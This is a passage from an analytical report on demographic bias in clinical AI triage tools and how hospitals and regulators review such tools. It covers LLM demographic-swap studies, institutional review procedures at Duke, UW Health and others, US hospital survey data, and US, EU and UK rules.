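Because language models read free text, researchers can also test them by giving them the same case several times, changing only the patient's stated demographics, and checking whether the answer changes.

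Lee and colleagues took real emergency cases from a public dataset of 205 patients and dropped those with too little information. They made 12 versions of each of the remaining 190 cases, one for each combination of two sexes and six racial categories, and gave all 2,280 to seven models. Five of the models assigned significantly different triage levels by race. The largest gap was in GPT-4o-mini, which gave Native Hawaiian women an average level of 2.38 and white men 3.05, equivalent to moving two thirds of the women up one level.

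This gap may be overstated. All the published averages for GPT-4o-mini are multiples of 1/65, which suggests that they cover only 65 of the 190 cases. The article doesn't explain why. If the model treated everyone alike in the other 125 cases, the gap would be about 0.23 of a level. For another model, Llama 3.1, the racial differences were statistically significant but never exceeded 0.06 of a level, which would hardly affect anyone's wait.

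The article's summary also overstates its results. Lee and colleagues write that every model showed significant bias and that white men were always the least favoured group. But their table shows no significant differences for Gemini 2.0 Flash or o3-mini, and white men came last or tied for last in only three of the seven models.

Asking the models to reason step by step generally reduced the demographic differences, and o3-mini, which always reasons this way, showed no significant ones. But o3-mini was not a safe choice for triage, because it gave 43% of patients a lower priority than the US nurses did, against 32% for GPT-4o with the same simple instructions. A hospital that tested only for demographic differences would have preferred o3-mini despite this higher error rate.

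*Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 demographic variations. According to a summary in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, the models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments more often for patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. For some LGBTQIA+ groups, they recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often. They also recommended advanced scans more often for high-income patients.

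Some of these differences would move disadvantaged patients up the queue, the opposite of what most reviewers would expect. Lee and colleagues suggest that developers may have overcorrected when trying to make models safer, but they can't test this. The favoured groups don't necessarily benefit, since an unnecessary invasive procedure or psychiatric assessment is a harm. Runquist (2026), in *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias*, notes that research on racial bias in healthcare AI has concentrated on Black patients and has gaps for other groups. A reviewer who compared only Black and white patients would have missed GPT-4o-mini's largest difference.

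Newer models haven't reliably solved the problem. Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), in *New Model, Old Risks*, tested GPT-5 on 500 emergency cases with 32 demographic labels and found no improvement over GPT-4o, and worse results on several measures. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5, and a hospital can't learn from these experiments how the models on sale in December 2026 behave.

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports a test of the consumer tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026, using 60 cases written by clinicians, each presented under 16 conditions. The tool recognised strokes and severe allergic reactions but gave advice that wasn't urgent enough for 52% of emergencies. Race, gender and barriers to care had no significant effect on its advice. TechBriefly (2026) adds that the confidence intervals were wide enough to include differences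 that would matter to patients, so this is weak evidence that the tool treats groups equally.

ChatGPT's advice changed when a friend or relative played down the symptoms. epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026) reports an odds ratio of 11.7 for a shift towards less urgent care. If 10% of answers would otherwise have been less urgent, that ratio would raise the share to about 57%. Families probably describe illness differently depending on their culture, language and experience of doctors. If so, a tool could disadvantage some groups even if it doesn't react to race.

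### What invented cases leave out

Changing patients' stated race would not have revealed the cost algorithm's bias, because the algorithm never received race and its scores would have stayed the same. The bias came from differences in the care that Black and white patients had received, and a test that changes only the race label removes those differences.

Suppose a triage nurse writes "severe chest pain" for one patient and "some chest discomfort" for another who feels the same. A model that responds only to the words will rank them differently, and swapping the patients' race won't reveal the problem. Kusner and Loftus (2020) likewise argue in *The long road to fairer algorithms* that experiments that change a name on a profile can underestimate discrimination, because few aspects of something as complicated as ethnicity are that easy to change. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency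 Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) tries to get closer to real records by varying 32 details that can stand in for a patient's background, and reports discriminatory behaviour through those details.

These experiments can also exaggerate the risk. A hospital might remove race from the text before it reaches the model, and a nurse might overrule a strange recommendation, although the doctors in the cost study corrected very little. A difference in triage level also isn't always an error. Lee and colleagues assume that sex and race should never affect it because the official guidelines contain no such rules, but they accept that sex in particular can be clinically relevant. They describe their work as an early evaluation, well before a clinical trial.

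Swapping demographics is still worth doing, because it takes little effort and a large difference is hard to justify. A hospital should run the test on its own recent cases, with the exact model and instructions it plans to use. It should also run the tool silently, without using its output in care, and check whether patients given the same triage level are equally ill in every group, for example by comparing how many needed intensive care. This recommendation is an inference, since none of these experiments followed a language model in a working emergency department, but the same kind of comparison would have revealed the problem with the cost algorithm.

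## Review procedures at other institutions

A hospital that buys a triage tool usually can't retrain it and may never see its training records. How much the hospital learns about the tool before deployment depends on what its reviewers ask the seller and test themselves. Several institutions have published forms and rules for these reviews, and a hypothetical purchase helps to compare them.

### A triage model with a hidden gap

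Suppose a company offers an emergency department a model that reads the triage nurse's note and the patient's vital signs, then flags patients who may be sicker than they look. The company says the model finds 84% of seriously ill patients, but it has published no breakdown by ethnicity. The department sees 150 patients a day, of whom 15 are seriously ill. Among all patients and among the seriously ill, 40% speak little English. Nurses talk to these patients through an interpreter and write shorter notes about them. The model's sensitivity is 0.85 for patients who speak English well and 0.65 for those who don't, but nobody knows this yet.

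At the company's test sites, only 5% of seriously ill patients spoke little English, so the gap hardly affected the overall figure:

$$0.95 \times 0.85 + 0.05 \times 0.65 = 0.84$$

At this hospital, the model's overall sensitivity would be 0.77. It would miss about two of the six seriously ill patients who speak little English and arrive each day.

Somebody has to ask about language to find the gap in the model's sensitivity, because the missing ethnic breakdown might not show it. If one in ten of the seriously ill Asian patients at the test sites spoke little English, the model's sensitivity for Asian patients there would be 0.83, which looks fine.

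### Questions about who is in the data

STANDING Together, an international project on the diversity of health data, addresses the earliest stage, when people compile or use a dataset. In its final recommendations, from 2024, the project asks compilers to describe which groups a dataset covers and explain the gaps. It asks developers to report how a tool performs for groups at risk of worse results.

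*The value of standards for health datasets in artificial intelligence-based applications* (Arora, Alderman and colleagues, 2023), part of the groundwork for the project, distinguishes between people who are missing from a dataset and people who are present but in the wrong category. People may be missing because they couldn't get care, their clinic kept no electronic records, or they chose not to share their data. People end up in the wrong category when a form offers too few options or an analyst merges small groups into "other". The triage company could have the second problem if it puts a recent refugee and an American-born lawyer in the same ethnic group and doesn't record their languages.

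Arora and colleagues also warn that the right proportions don't correct the bad labels that result when doctors misdiagnose one group more often.

A company that followed the recommendations would have to tell the hospital whether its data included information on language, which would be useful to know. But the company could honestly document that it has no such information and still sell the model, since the recommendations don't give anyone the power to stop the sale. The experts Arora and colleagues surveyed generally wanted robust guidelines but had mixed views on how to put them into practice.

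The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, designed a procedure with a stronger sanction in 2022. It applies to developers who want medical images from a planned national NHS collection. Applicants write an assessment of the harms and benefits their project might cause, discuss it with patients and members of the public in a workshop, and revise it. A data access committee then considers the assessment when deciding whether to release the images. Accepted applicants publish the assessment and update it later.

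If the triage model also read chest X-rays and the company needed NHS images to build it, the company would have to answer patients' questions before it had spent much on development. Someone in the workshop might ask about interpreters, but this is less likely if the workshop is only in English. A company that had trained its model elsewhere could avoid the procedure. The committee decides on access to data, so a hospital would still need its own review to check whether the finished model suits its patients.

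Others want such documentation to be compulsory. According to Digital Health Insights, the US civil rights organisation NAACP calls in its white paper *Building a Healthier Future* (2025) for councils that record which populations the training data represent. It also calls for mandatory documentation of each algorithm's performance across demographic groups, and a plain-language equity report every quarter. In England, the NHS Race and Health Observatory made a similar demand for racial equity across NHS AI in September 2026, after a meeting with organisations including the Department of Health (Bone, 2026, *Anti-racism requirements should be mandated across AI, says NHS race body*).

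### What a buyer can demand before signing

A hospital has the most leverage before it signs the contract. Runquist writes for the leaders who decide what to buy, and provides an equity checklist to use before procurement, sample contract clauses, and criteria for deciding when a model should keep race or ancestry as an input. Runquist also assigns particular decisions to particular leaders, rather than leaving equity as a general responsibility, and offers a tiered approach for small hospitals and those that mainly serve poorer patients.

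One of Runquist's imperatives is to demand transparency from vendors, so a hospital that followed it would ask the triage company for the missing breakdown. If the company said it didn't have one, the hospital would have to either refuse the model or work out the breakdown itself.

A contract can make the second option safer. One useful clause for this purchase would let the hospital run the model silently on its own patients, compare the results by language, and cancel without penalty if the gap exceeded an agreed limit. Another would require the company to announce new versions in advance. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers*, a proposal for reviewing heart disease tools, treats a version change or a shift in the population as grounds for reassessment.

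Runquist focuses mainly on race and ethnicity, so reviewers would have to make sure that language was on their list. *Human-centered AI in healthcare teams* recommends examining training data by language, disability and type of insurance as well. It also recommends asking, before anyone builds a model, whose problem it is supposed to solve.

The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a US group that writes guidelines for the industry, takes a more standardised approach. Its *Assurance Reporting Checklist* (2024) turns CHAI's principles, including fairness and safety, into detailed yes/no questions. Teams first answer the questions about their own tool, and an independent reviewer can use the answers later. CHAI's *Responsible AI Checklist* (2025) includes a rating of clinical risk and a tool for evaluating the impact on populations.

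Yes/no questions would be risky in a review of the triage model. If a reviewer asked whether the developers had compared performance across patient groups, the company could truthfully answer yes after comparing men with women. The reviewer would need to ask which groups they compared, how many ill patients each group contained, and what the results were.

### Checks on the hospital's own patients

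Duke Health, a health system in North Carolina, requires staff to register every electronic algorithm that may affect patient care. The requirement covers simple rules that clinicians have agreed on as well as machine learning, according to Duke AI Health's *New Requirements For Algorithms that Involve Patient Care at Duke*. Duke AI Health's *Duke Authors Introduce Framework for Clinical Algorithm Oversight* describes how an oversight committee with three specialised subcommittees follows each algorithm from development to daily use.

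The process has four phases. *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* describes the first two, in which a team tests the model on past records and then runs it silently on live data. The third phase is a demonstration in practice, and the fourth is general deployment. The team must pass a checkpoint between phases, and *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* compares these checkpoints to the stop points in software regulation.

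One of Duke Health's draft forms for fast-track reviews, the *Impact Potential Checkpoint* (2024), lists what a team has to supply for an external tool: published evidence that the tool is valid, a plan for testing it locally, and a definition of the "baseline truth" against which to judge its output. The team also has to justify the local threshold and consider the effects of false positives and false negatives. The triage company could meet the first requirement with an article reporting its overall result, and the hospital's team could meet the second with a plan that didn't mention language.

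The next form, Duke Health's *Real-World Readiness Checkpoint* (2024), is more demanding. It lists conclusions about safety, efficacy, fairness and equity from prospective data, along with fairness measures for later monitoring and criteria for retiring the tool. Reviewers would therefore have to report on fairness using data from the hospital's own patients. Whether they found the gap would depend on which groups they chose and how many patients they examined.

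Both forms mention validation on a "small, representative cohort", such as by reading charts. If the team read 100 charts from the emergency department, about ten patients would be seriously ill, and four of those would speak little English. The model would miss one or two of the four on average. But even a model with a sensitivity of 0.85 for these patients would miss at least one in about half of such samples, so the result wouldn't show that the model performs worse for them. Running the model silently for two weeks would provide about 84 seriously ill patients with little English, enough to detect a gap of this size. Duke might also put a triage model through its full review, which may require more than the fast track.

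UW Health, the University of Wisconsin's health system, also tests vendors' models on its own patients. *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment* (Liao, Adelaine and colleagues, 2022) describes a central committee that sets up a smaller group for each application. Past groups have checked performance on the whole patient population and on specific demographics. The committee's principles also cover the number of alarms and whether the action that follows a flag improves health. Its members include a law professor and staff from the office for diversity, equity and inclusion.

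This should catch the language gap if the group for the triage model treats language as a demographic characteristic. But Liao and colleagues acknowledge that the committee may not know about AI inside a larger product that the vendor doesn't market as an algorithm. If the triage model came as a feature of new emergency department software, the hospital might switch it on without ethical review.

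The committee also doesn't necessarily oversee FDA-approved devices that have well-documented performance and that the hospital can't modify. Liao and colleagues give the example of software that reads retinal photographs. This exemption seems too broad, since the buyers in Punjab had to withdraw an FDA-approved eye tool after it performed badly with their patients and camera.

The Health AI Partnership, which helps US health systems adopt AI, groups its questions under eight decision points, from choosing a problem, through testing a tool locally, to updating or retiring it. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation (2024) has used these decision points to teach other organisations about AI governance.

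The partnership's equity procedure, Health Equity Across the AI Lifecycle (HEAAL), has 37 steps for an existing tool and 34 for a new one. Each step specifies who should take part and which data they need. The steps cover accountability, fairness, fitness for purpose, reliability and validity, and transparency. Fitness for purpose is the most promising for the triage model, because a reviewer would have to ask whether a tool that depends on written notes suits a department where many conversations go through an interpreter. A reviewer could ask that before seeing any data. The procedure's weakness is probably its length. At two hours a step, 37 steps would take nearly two working weeks, and a hospital short of time may skip the ones that need outside participants.

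### Who takes part in the decisions

A written procedure doesn't show who actually made the decisions. *The algorithm journey map* (Boag, Hasan and colleagues, 2024) reconstructs the whole process behind Sepsis Watch, which predicts sepsis at Duke, from 20 interviews with six members of the team that built the tool.

Health system leaders chose the project through an innovation competition that began in 2015. The research ethics committee allowed the team to use past records without patients' consent. Physician leaders approved the prototype, and regulatory staff later decided that the tool wasn't a medical device. After a silent trial, physician leaders approved it again. The team met the chief nursing officer only after this second approval, and learned that it had left out the nurse leaders whose staff and training budgets it needed.

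The nurses who would use the tool had been involved earlier and had changed it substantially. The team had planned a dashboard of high-risk patients, but the nurses wanted help managing treatment too, so the designers built a tool that follows each patient from triage to treatment. The designers also dropped a graph of each patient's risk over time because they worried users would read too much into the trend.

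The team found a value mismatch in the organisation. The nurses reported to cardiology, which wasn't primarily responsible for the quality of sepsis care, so their managers had little reason to give them time for the tool. Hospital leaders moved the nurses into a new programme responsible for the quality of sepsis care. This was a much bigger change than rewording a form, and the tool might have gone unused without it.

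An early decision about which patients the tool would serve was hard to reverse. Clinicians thought nobody would use the tool in intensive care, so the team excluded data recorded after a patient's transfer there. When a user later asked to extend the tool to general wards, the team had to start a new project. A reviewer who first asks about the deployment population just before go-live may be too late to change it easily.

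Patients weren't involved at any step. The interviewees readily said they should have involved nurse leaders sooner, but Boag and colleagues note that the idea of including patients didn't come up. This is perhaps unsurprising, since all the interviewees were on the innovation team. The project began years before Duke's oversight programme, so it isn't evidence that the programme ignores patients. But the fast-track forms from 2024 don't list patients' views among the evidence either.

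Patients could identify risks in the triage model that accuracy figures would not show. Someone who speaks little English might point out that relatives often translate at night because interpreters are hard to get. ChatGPT Health gave less urgent advice when a relative played down the symptoms, and a model that reads notes based on a relative's account could make a similar mistake.

### Evidence that a review stopped or changed a tool

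Most of these procedures exist in public only as descriptions:

| Procedure | When it applies | Who can stop the tool | Published evidence of use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| STANDING Together | When someone compiles or uses a dataset | Nobody directly | Description only |
| NHS imaging assessment | Before a developer gets the images | Data access committee, by refusing data | Description only |
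| Runquist's checklist and clauses | Before purchase | The hospital's leaders | Description only |
| CHAI's checklists | During development and evaluation | Whoever adopts them | Description only |
| Health AI Partnership and HEAAL | From choosing a problem to retirement | The health system | A case-based workshop, used to develop HEAAL |
| Duke's oversight | From development to daily use | Oversight committee | 52 models under management by 2022 |
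| UW Health's committee | Before go-live and at intervals afterwards | The committee | Ten deployments, two retirements, one tool stopped |

The number for Duke comes from Bedoya, Economou-Zavlanos and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for the oversight and local deployment*. The number shows that the committee oversees many models, but not whether it has improved or rejected any. Duke's later guide, *Translating ethical and quality principles for the effective, safe and fair development*, illustrates the process with four technologies that went through review. It concludes only that the process "can lead to" safer and fairer algorithms, not that it did.

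UW Health provides the clearest case of a stopped tool. Reviewers judged that the tool performed too poorly and stopped it before staff had used it in care. Liao and colleagues don't say which tool it was or whether it did worse for a particular group, so this is evidence that the committee can reject a tool, but not that it does so for ethical reasons. In one of the two retirements, by contrast, the hospital dropped a model that predicted busy days in the emergency department because it had increased its regular staffing and no longer needed the predictions.

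Sepsis Watch is the best-documented example of a tool that changed before it went live, but the changes came from conversations with nurses rather than from a formal equity review. The procedures aren't independent of one another. Michael Pencina, who co-chairs Duke's oversight committee, co-founded CHAI, and Duke researchers worked on both HEAAL and the journey map. If several procedures recommend the same step, that may reflect one group's experience.

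### Whether checklists lead to decisions

A sceptic could say that these procedures mostly produce paperwork. A team can complete every form for the triage model, record that it "considered" fairness, and switch the model on without fixing the mismatch. The people who fill in the forms usually want the tool, and reporting a concern doesn't help their careers.

*Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* cites a review of 25 frameworks for putting clinical AI into practice, in which 84% of the frameworks covered planning but only 24% covered improvement after deployment. Reviewers therefore have much more guidance on planning than on what to do when a deployed tool performs poorly. Their workload is also growing, so each tool will get less attention if the number of reviewers stays the same. An executive at one health system told HealthLeaders that about 15% of its digital health applications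 openly used AI, and that the share could reach 60% within a year.

Boag and colleagues documented one tool in great detail, but they would rather concentrate documentation on a few important decisions than document every tool this thoroughly.

A form can make it easier to refuse approval. Without one, a committee member who has doubts must argue without data that the triage model may be unfair, against colleagues who are keen to start. If the rules require results broken down by patients' language, the member only has to point out that they are missing. A form also records who knew about a problem, which matters if a patient is later harmed.

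A review procedure is convincing only if a missing or bad answer has consequences. Stanford's reviewers asked in writing for a count of non-white patients in the leg-artery project, and the project advanced without it. The hospital buying the triage model could avoid this by agreeing before the silent run that the model won't go live if its measured sensitivity is more than ten percentage points lower for patients with little English than for everyone else.

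Two weeks of data would include about 84 seriously ill patients with little English and 126 others. With the true gap of 20 points, the rule would stop the model about 95% of the time. If the model had a sensitivity of 0.85 for both groups, the rule would stop it by mistake only about 2% of the time. The hospital would also need to identify the seriously ill patients without relying on the triage level, since nurses may have underrated the same patients.

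The hospital could still reconsider the model after stopping it. The company might improve it, or the hospital might discover that nurses currently recognise only half of the seriously ill patients who speak little English. In that case, even a sensitivity of 0.65 could help these patients, provided that nurses didn't take the absence of a flag as reassurance. The form should therefore record how well existing care works for the same patients, so that the committee can compare the two.

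## How often hospitals review for bias, and what rules require

Duke, Stanford and UW Health have published how they review AI tools, but most hospitals haven't. The best evidence of what the rest do is a yearly questionnaire on information technology that the American Hospital Association sends to every US hospital. The person who knows most about the hospital's software, usually the chief information officer, fills it in.

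In *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (2025), Paige Nong and colleagues analysed hospitals' answers to a 2023 survey. About 65% of hospitals used predictive models connected to their electronic records, according to MedTech Dive. Of those hospitals, 61% had tested models for accuracy on their own health system's data and 44% had tested them for bias, according to Healthcare Dive.

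The second figure led to headlines that fewer than half of these hospitals check for bias, including one on the lead author's university site (McDill (2025), in *New study analyzes hospitals’ use of AI-assisted predictive tools for accuracy*). A later federal analysis suggests a milder reading. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, split the answers by how many of its models a hospital had tested:

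| Type of evaluation | 2023: all or most models | 2023: some or few | 2024: all or most models | 2024: some or few | 2024: don't know |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 63% | 17% | 71% | 11% | 15% |
| Bias | 44% | 29% | 57% | 17% | 21% |
| Monitoring after go-live | Not asked | Not asked | 58% | 20% | 18% |

The 44% are hospitals that had tested all or most of their models for bias. Another 29% had tested some or a few, so nearly three quarters had tested at least one. That total hardly changed in 2024, but more hospitals reported testing most of their models.

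The "don't know" column is more worrying. In 2024, at one in five hospitals using these models, the person who knew most about the hospital's software didn't know whether anyone had tested the models for bias. If the percentages in each row share a denominator, only about 5% of hospitals said they had tested none of their models.

*Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* gives almost identical figures, with bias testing of all or most models rising from 45% to 56.9%. The two sets of figures match so closely that they probably come from the same questionnaire, in which case they don't independently confirm the trend.

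### What a "yes" establishes

*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* describes the 2024 questionnaire as asking what proportion of a hospital's predictive AI had been evaluated "using data from their hospital or health system". Under that wording, if a chain of 20 hospitals tests a sepsis model only at its main teaching hospital, all 20 can count the model as evaluated, although 19 of them contributed no patients to the test. Epic's sepsis model needed very different thresholds at Michigan and Emory to find the same share of cases, so a test at one hospital may be a poor guide to how a model performs at another.

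We also can't tell from a yes when the hospital did the test, which groups it compared, how many ill patients each group contained or what happened next. The Philadelphia team that ran its intensive-care model silently could truthfully answer yes to the bias question, even though it had too few emergencies to tell whether the gap it found between white and Black patients was real.

The question also doesn't cover most of what an ethical review looks for. A hospital could test each model for bias without asking patients what they want from the model or checking whether it will reach the people its proposers said it would. Stanford's leg-artery tool could have passed a bias test even though its goal didn't match its patients.

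Non-response adds another uncertainty, since the response rate was 58% in 2023 and 51% in 2024. Chang and colleagues gave extra weight to the kinds of hospital that were less likely to respond, which is probably why they report that 71% used predictive AI when the raw counts give 76%. Weighting can correct for a shortage of small hospitals among the respondents, but not for the possibility that small hospitals that respond are better organised than similar ones that don't. If 57% of responding users tested most of their models for bias but only 30% of non-responding users did, the true share would be about 44%.

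The share of hospitals that test probably understates the share of patients treated in hospitals that test. The survey counts a 20-bed hospital and a 900-bed hospital equally, and larger hospitals are more likely to report testing.

### Which hospitals use and test models

In 2024, 86% of hospitals belonging to a multi-hospital system used predictive AI, compared with 37% of independent ones. Among urban hospitals, 81% used it, as did 56% of rural ones. Half of critical access hospitals, which are small and far from any other hospital, used it. Among customers of the biggest records vendor, 90% used predictive AI, compared with 50% of customers of other vendors.

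These differences overlap because independent hospitals are also more likely to be small and rural. After the adoption study adjusted for such characteristics, system membership was still associated with a 26.8-point higher likelihood of adoption, roughly half the raw gap.

Nong and colleagues found that hospitals were more likely to evaluate models locally if they had higher operating margins, belonged to a system or had built their own models, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. Hospitals that can build models already employ people who can test them, which explains the last difference. Hospitals in deprived areas were less likely to use models. It isn't clear whether this harms their patients overall, because they miss out on useful models but also avoid bad ones.

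Nong and her team suggest that possible reasons for not testing include cost, a lack of technical staff, no financial reward, underestimating the harm and believing that nobody requires it (Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*). The survey didn't measure how much each reason matters.

The mix of tools is also changing. Among hospitals using predictive AI, the share using it to simplify or automate billing rose from 36% to 61% in a year, and the share using it for scheduling rose from 51% to 67%. The concern about Stanford's coding tool was that it could raise what patients pay. A bias test is the wrong way to check for this, because a billing tool can be equally accurate for every group and still raise patients' bills.

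### How academic centres make the decision

Nong and colleagues interviewed leaders at 13 academic medical centres for a 2024 article in *NEJM AI*. Some centres had well-defined procedures for governing predictive tools, some were still setting them up, and others relied on particular people and their working relationships.

Informal review can work if the people doing it are conscientious. But their knowledge is lost when they leave, and a nurse with a concern may not know whom to tell. Formal procedures also have gaps. Duke's sepsis team, for example, learned late that it had left out the nurse leaders.

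Chang and colleagues report that by 2024, 66% of hospitals using predictive AI had a specific committee or task force accountable for evaluating it. Of the hospitals using predictive AI, 74% had more than one accountable body, and about a quarter had four. They compare this shared accountability with banking, where operating staff, risk managers and internal auditors each check the same model.

The comparison with banks is slightly too favorable to hospitals, because banks give each of these groups a separate job. Several groups were involved in Stanford's leg-artery project, but it still advanced without the count of non-white patients that one group had requested.

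### What US law requires

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money, which includes nearly all US hospitals. Under a rule that the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) finalised in 2024, a hospital must make reasonable efforts to identify "patient care decision support tools" that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input. It must also make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool it identifies. Both duties have been compulsory since 1 May 2025 and cover paper flowcharts as well as AI.

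A hospital's specific duty to examine a tool depends on the tool's inputs, so it may not cover a tool that discriminates without using a listed characteristic. The hypothetical triage model, which reads nurses' notes and misses more of the seriously ill patients who speak little English, has no field for national origin. Unless the notes mention age or another listed characteristic, and someone counts that as an input, the hospital has no specific duty to examine the model. The general ban on discrimination still applies, and US law often treats discrimination by language as discrimination by national origin. The hospital could therefore break the law because of a disparity it had no specific duty to look for.

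HHS also said the specific duty doesn't cover administrative uses such as billing and patient scheduling, the two fastest-growing uses in the survey. The phrase "reasonable efforts" is vague, too. HHS said it would consider a hospital's size and resources, which is fair to a rural hospital but means that the tools used on its patients may be checked less thoroughly.

From January 2025, a second rule required companies that make government-certified electronic records software to give users a standard set of information about the predictive tools they supply. It includes the patients a tool is intended for, the demographic make-up of the training data, how relevant those data are to the intended setting, and what the developer did to make the tool fair. This is nearly everything a reviewer needs from a vendor to compare the training population with the hospital's own patients. The rule could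 cover many tools, because 80% of hospitals using predictive AI in 2024 got at least some of it from their records supplier.

The disclosure rule is the less secure of the two. In December 2025, HHS proposed removing the disclosure requirements as part of a wider cut in its certification rules. President Trump had earlier rescinded the Biden administration's executive order on AI, but that didn't repeal the requirements, because an agency has to change a regulation through its own procedure. Runquist, writing in late November 2026, describes federal requirements as being narrowed and considers how well a health system's own governance works when that happens. Whatever HHS does, a hospital can demand the information in its purchase contract.

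Neither rule requires a hospital to compare the patients a tool will reach with the patients it is supposed to help. A developer could accurately disclose the tool's intended population, and a hospital could reduce the risk of discrimination, without anyone noticing that the tool's stated goal doesn't fit the local clinic.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, places duties on "deployers", the organisations that use an AI system, as well as on the companies that sell it. Its high-risk category includes systems for triaging emergency patients and many medical devices that need approval from an outside assessor. A hospital using a high-risk system must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, monitor how it works and keep its logs. If the hospital controls the input data, it must make sure they are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's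 purpose.

For certain listed uses, including emergency triage, public bodies and private providers of public services must also assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before first use. The assessment must cover which groups the system is likely to affect in that setting and how it could harm them. Of the legal duties described here, this is the closest to an ethical review before deployment. A hospital assessing the triage model would have to write down who comes to its emergency department, and might well think of patients who need interpreters. But the duty doesn't cover software that counts as high-risk only because it is a medical device, so a hospital could start using a tool for reading retinal photographs without doing this assessment.

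Under the original EU AI Act, duties for high-risk AI would start on 2 August 2026 for listed uses such as emergency triage and on 2 August 2027 for medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, respectively. On either timetable, the duties for medical devices don't bind hospitals in December 2026. The duties for emergency triage apply by then only if the postponement did not take legal effect before August 2026.

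### Guidance and accreditation

The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, published guidance on the responsible use of AI with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) in September 2025. It advises hospitals to set up a governance structure, tell patients about AI where appropriate, assess risk and bias, monitor tools in use, train staff and report safety incidents confidentially. The guidance is voluntary, so a hospital that ignores it doesn't lose its accreditation. The two organisations planned to follow it with a voluntary certification.

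This could still change behaviour more than an unenforced law, because hospitals are used to preparing for Joint Commission inspections. But accreditors mostly examine an organisation's procedures. An inspector can confirm that a hospital has a committee and a bias policy much more easily than that the committee understands statistics such as confidence intervals.

URAC, another US accreditor, has a programme for healthcare AI. *Under the Microscope* (Gaikwad, 2026) is a first-hand account of going through it. An organisation that has just earned an accreditation has an interest in presenting it as rigorous, so better evidence of rigour would be a list of tools that accredited hospitals changed or rejected because of the programme.

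### The United Kingdom

NHS trusts, the organisations that run hospitals in England, choose their own AI tools. In January 2026 a health minister told Parliament that the government had not carried out a central equality impact assessment of the growing use of AI in the NHS. The minister said trusts were expected to ensure their tools were safe, ethical, effective and equitable (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). The Equality Act 2010 requires trusts to consider how their decisions, including decisions to buy AI, affect people with protected characteristics such as race, sex and disability, but it doesn't specify a statistical test for bias.

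The Faculty of Public Health, a professional body, complained to a national inquiry that nobody has to test a tool under real conditions before deployment. It argued that evidence from one part of the UK doesn't carry over to another, because populations, data quality and computer systems differ.

That inquiry was the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026), which the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) set up in September 2025 to advise the government. HTN's *National Commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026) reports that the commission's call for evidence drew 761 responses. Of the respondents, 73% disagreed that the current rules are enough to ensure safety and performance. People who answer such a call usually have strong views, so the figure doesn't represent the public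 or NHS staff.

The Commission published its recommendations on 10 September 2026. It recommends that the MHRA authorise new AI models in stages, with close supervision at first and fuller authorisation once a model has performed well in practice. It also recommends continuous monitoring, a way for the public to search for a device's safety information, and stronger enforcement powers (MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint to accelerate safe* (2026)).

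According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, the Commission treats health equity as a critical part of safety and performance. It recommends that contracts set out which risks the manufacturer controls and which the hospital controls, so that frontline staff aren't left with all the responsibility after a tool goes live. It also recommends that the health departments develop a toolbox for hospitals to assess whether they are ready to use a product, and that hospitals share what they learn.

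The staged route could work against equity, because early deployments might go to providers that can demonstrate they are ready for AI. If those are mostly large teaching hospitals in cities, the early evidence will come from their patients, and a model could earn fuller authorisation before anyone has tried it in a poor coastal town. The MHRA could prevent this by requiring some early sites to serve the groups for whom there is least evidence, and by helping those sites prepare.

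The Commission also drew on research by the Health Foundation, a charity, reported in *The public’s views on the regulation of AI in health care* (Thornton, Gardner and colleagues, 2026). The research included workshops with 78 members of the public in Cardiff, Milton Keynes and York. One of the resulting principles is that AI should not lead to worse care for any group.

This principle could mean comparing a group's care with the care it got before, or with the care other groups get, and the two comparisons can lead to different conclusions. Suppose nurses currently recognise half of the seriously ill patients in each of two groups, and a triage tool raises this to 85% in the first and 65% in the second. Neither group gets worse care than before, though the second now gets worse care than the first. A regulator that adopts the principle will have to specify which comparison it means.

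The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October 2026, in a response published by the MHRA. Acceptance doesn't make them law, and the response sets out only initial priorities and next steps. For now, software will also stay outside device regulation if it's intended only to transcribe or summarise consultations, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review, because it isn't a medical device under the MHRA's recent guidance. The hospital's own review may be the main check on such software, as with exempt software in the United States.

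The NHS Race and Health Observatory published *Towards Trustworthy, Equitable AI in the NHS* within about a week of the Commission's report, after a roundtable in July. The Observatory wants patients from diverse communities to be involved early (NHS Race and Health Observatory's *Observatory urges race equity to be central to the future of AI* (2026)), and Bone reports that it wants anti-racism requirements to be mandatory across AI. The paper has no legal force. Mandatory requirements would go further than the minister's answer in January, which set only an expectation for trusts to meet.

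### Who should do the reviewing

The argument for leaving review to each hospital is that only the hospital knows its patients, its staff and why it wants the tool. *Moving beyond the benchmarks*, a 2026 article, argues that evaluation must be based on the setting and population where a tool will be used, and attributes most failures of predictive performance to differences between populations. Its example is Epic's first sepsis model, which performed far worse at the University of Michigan than advertised.

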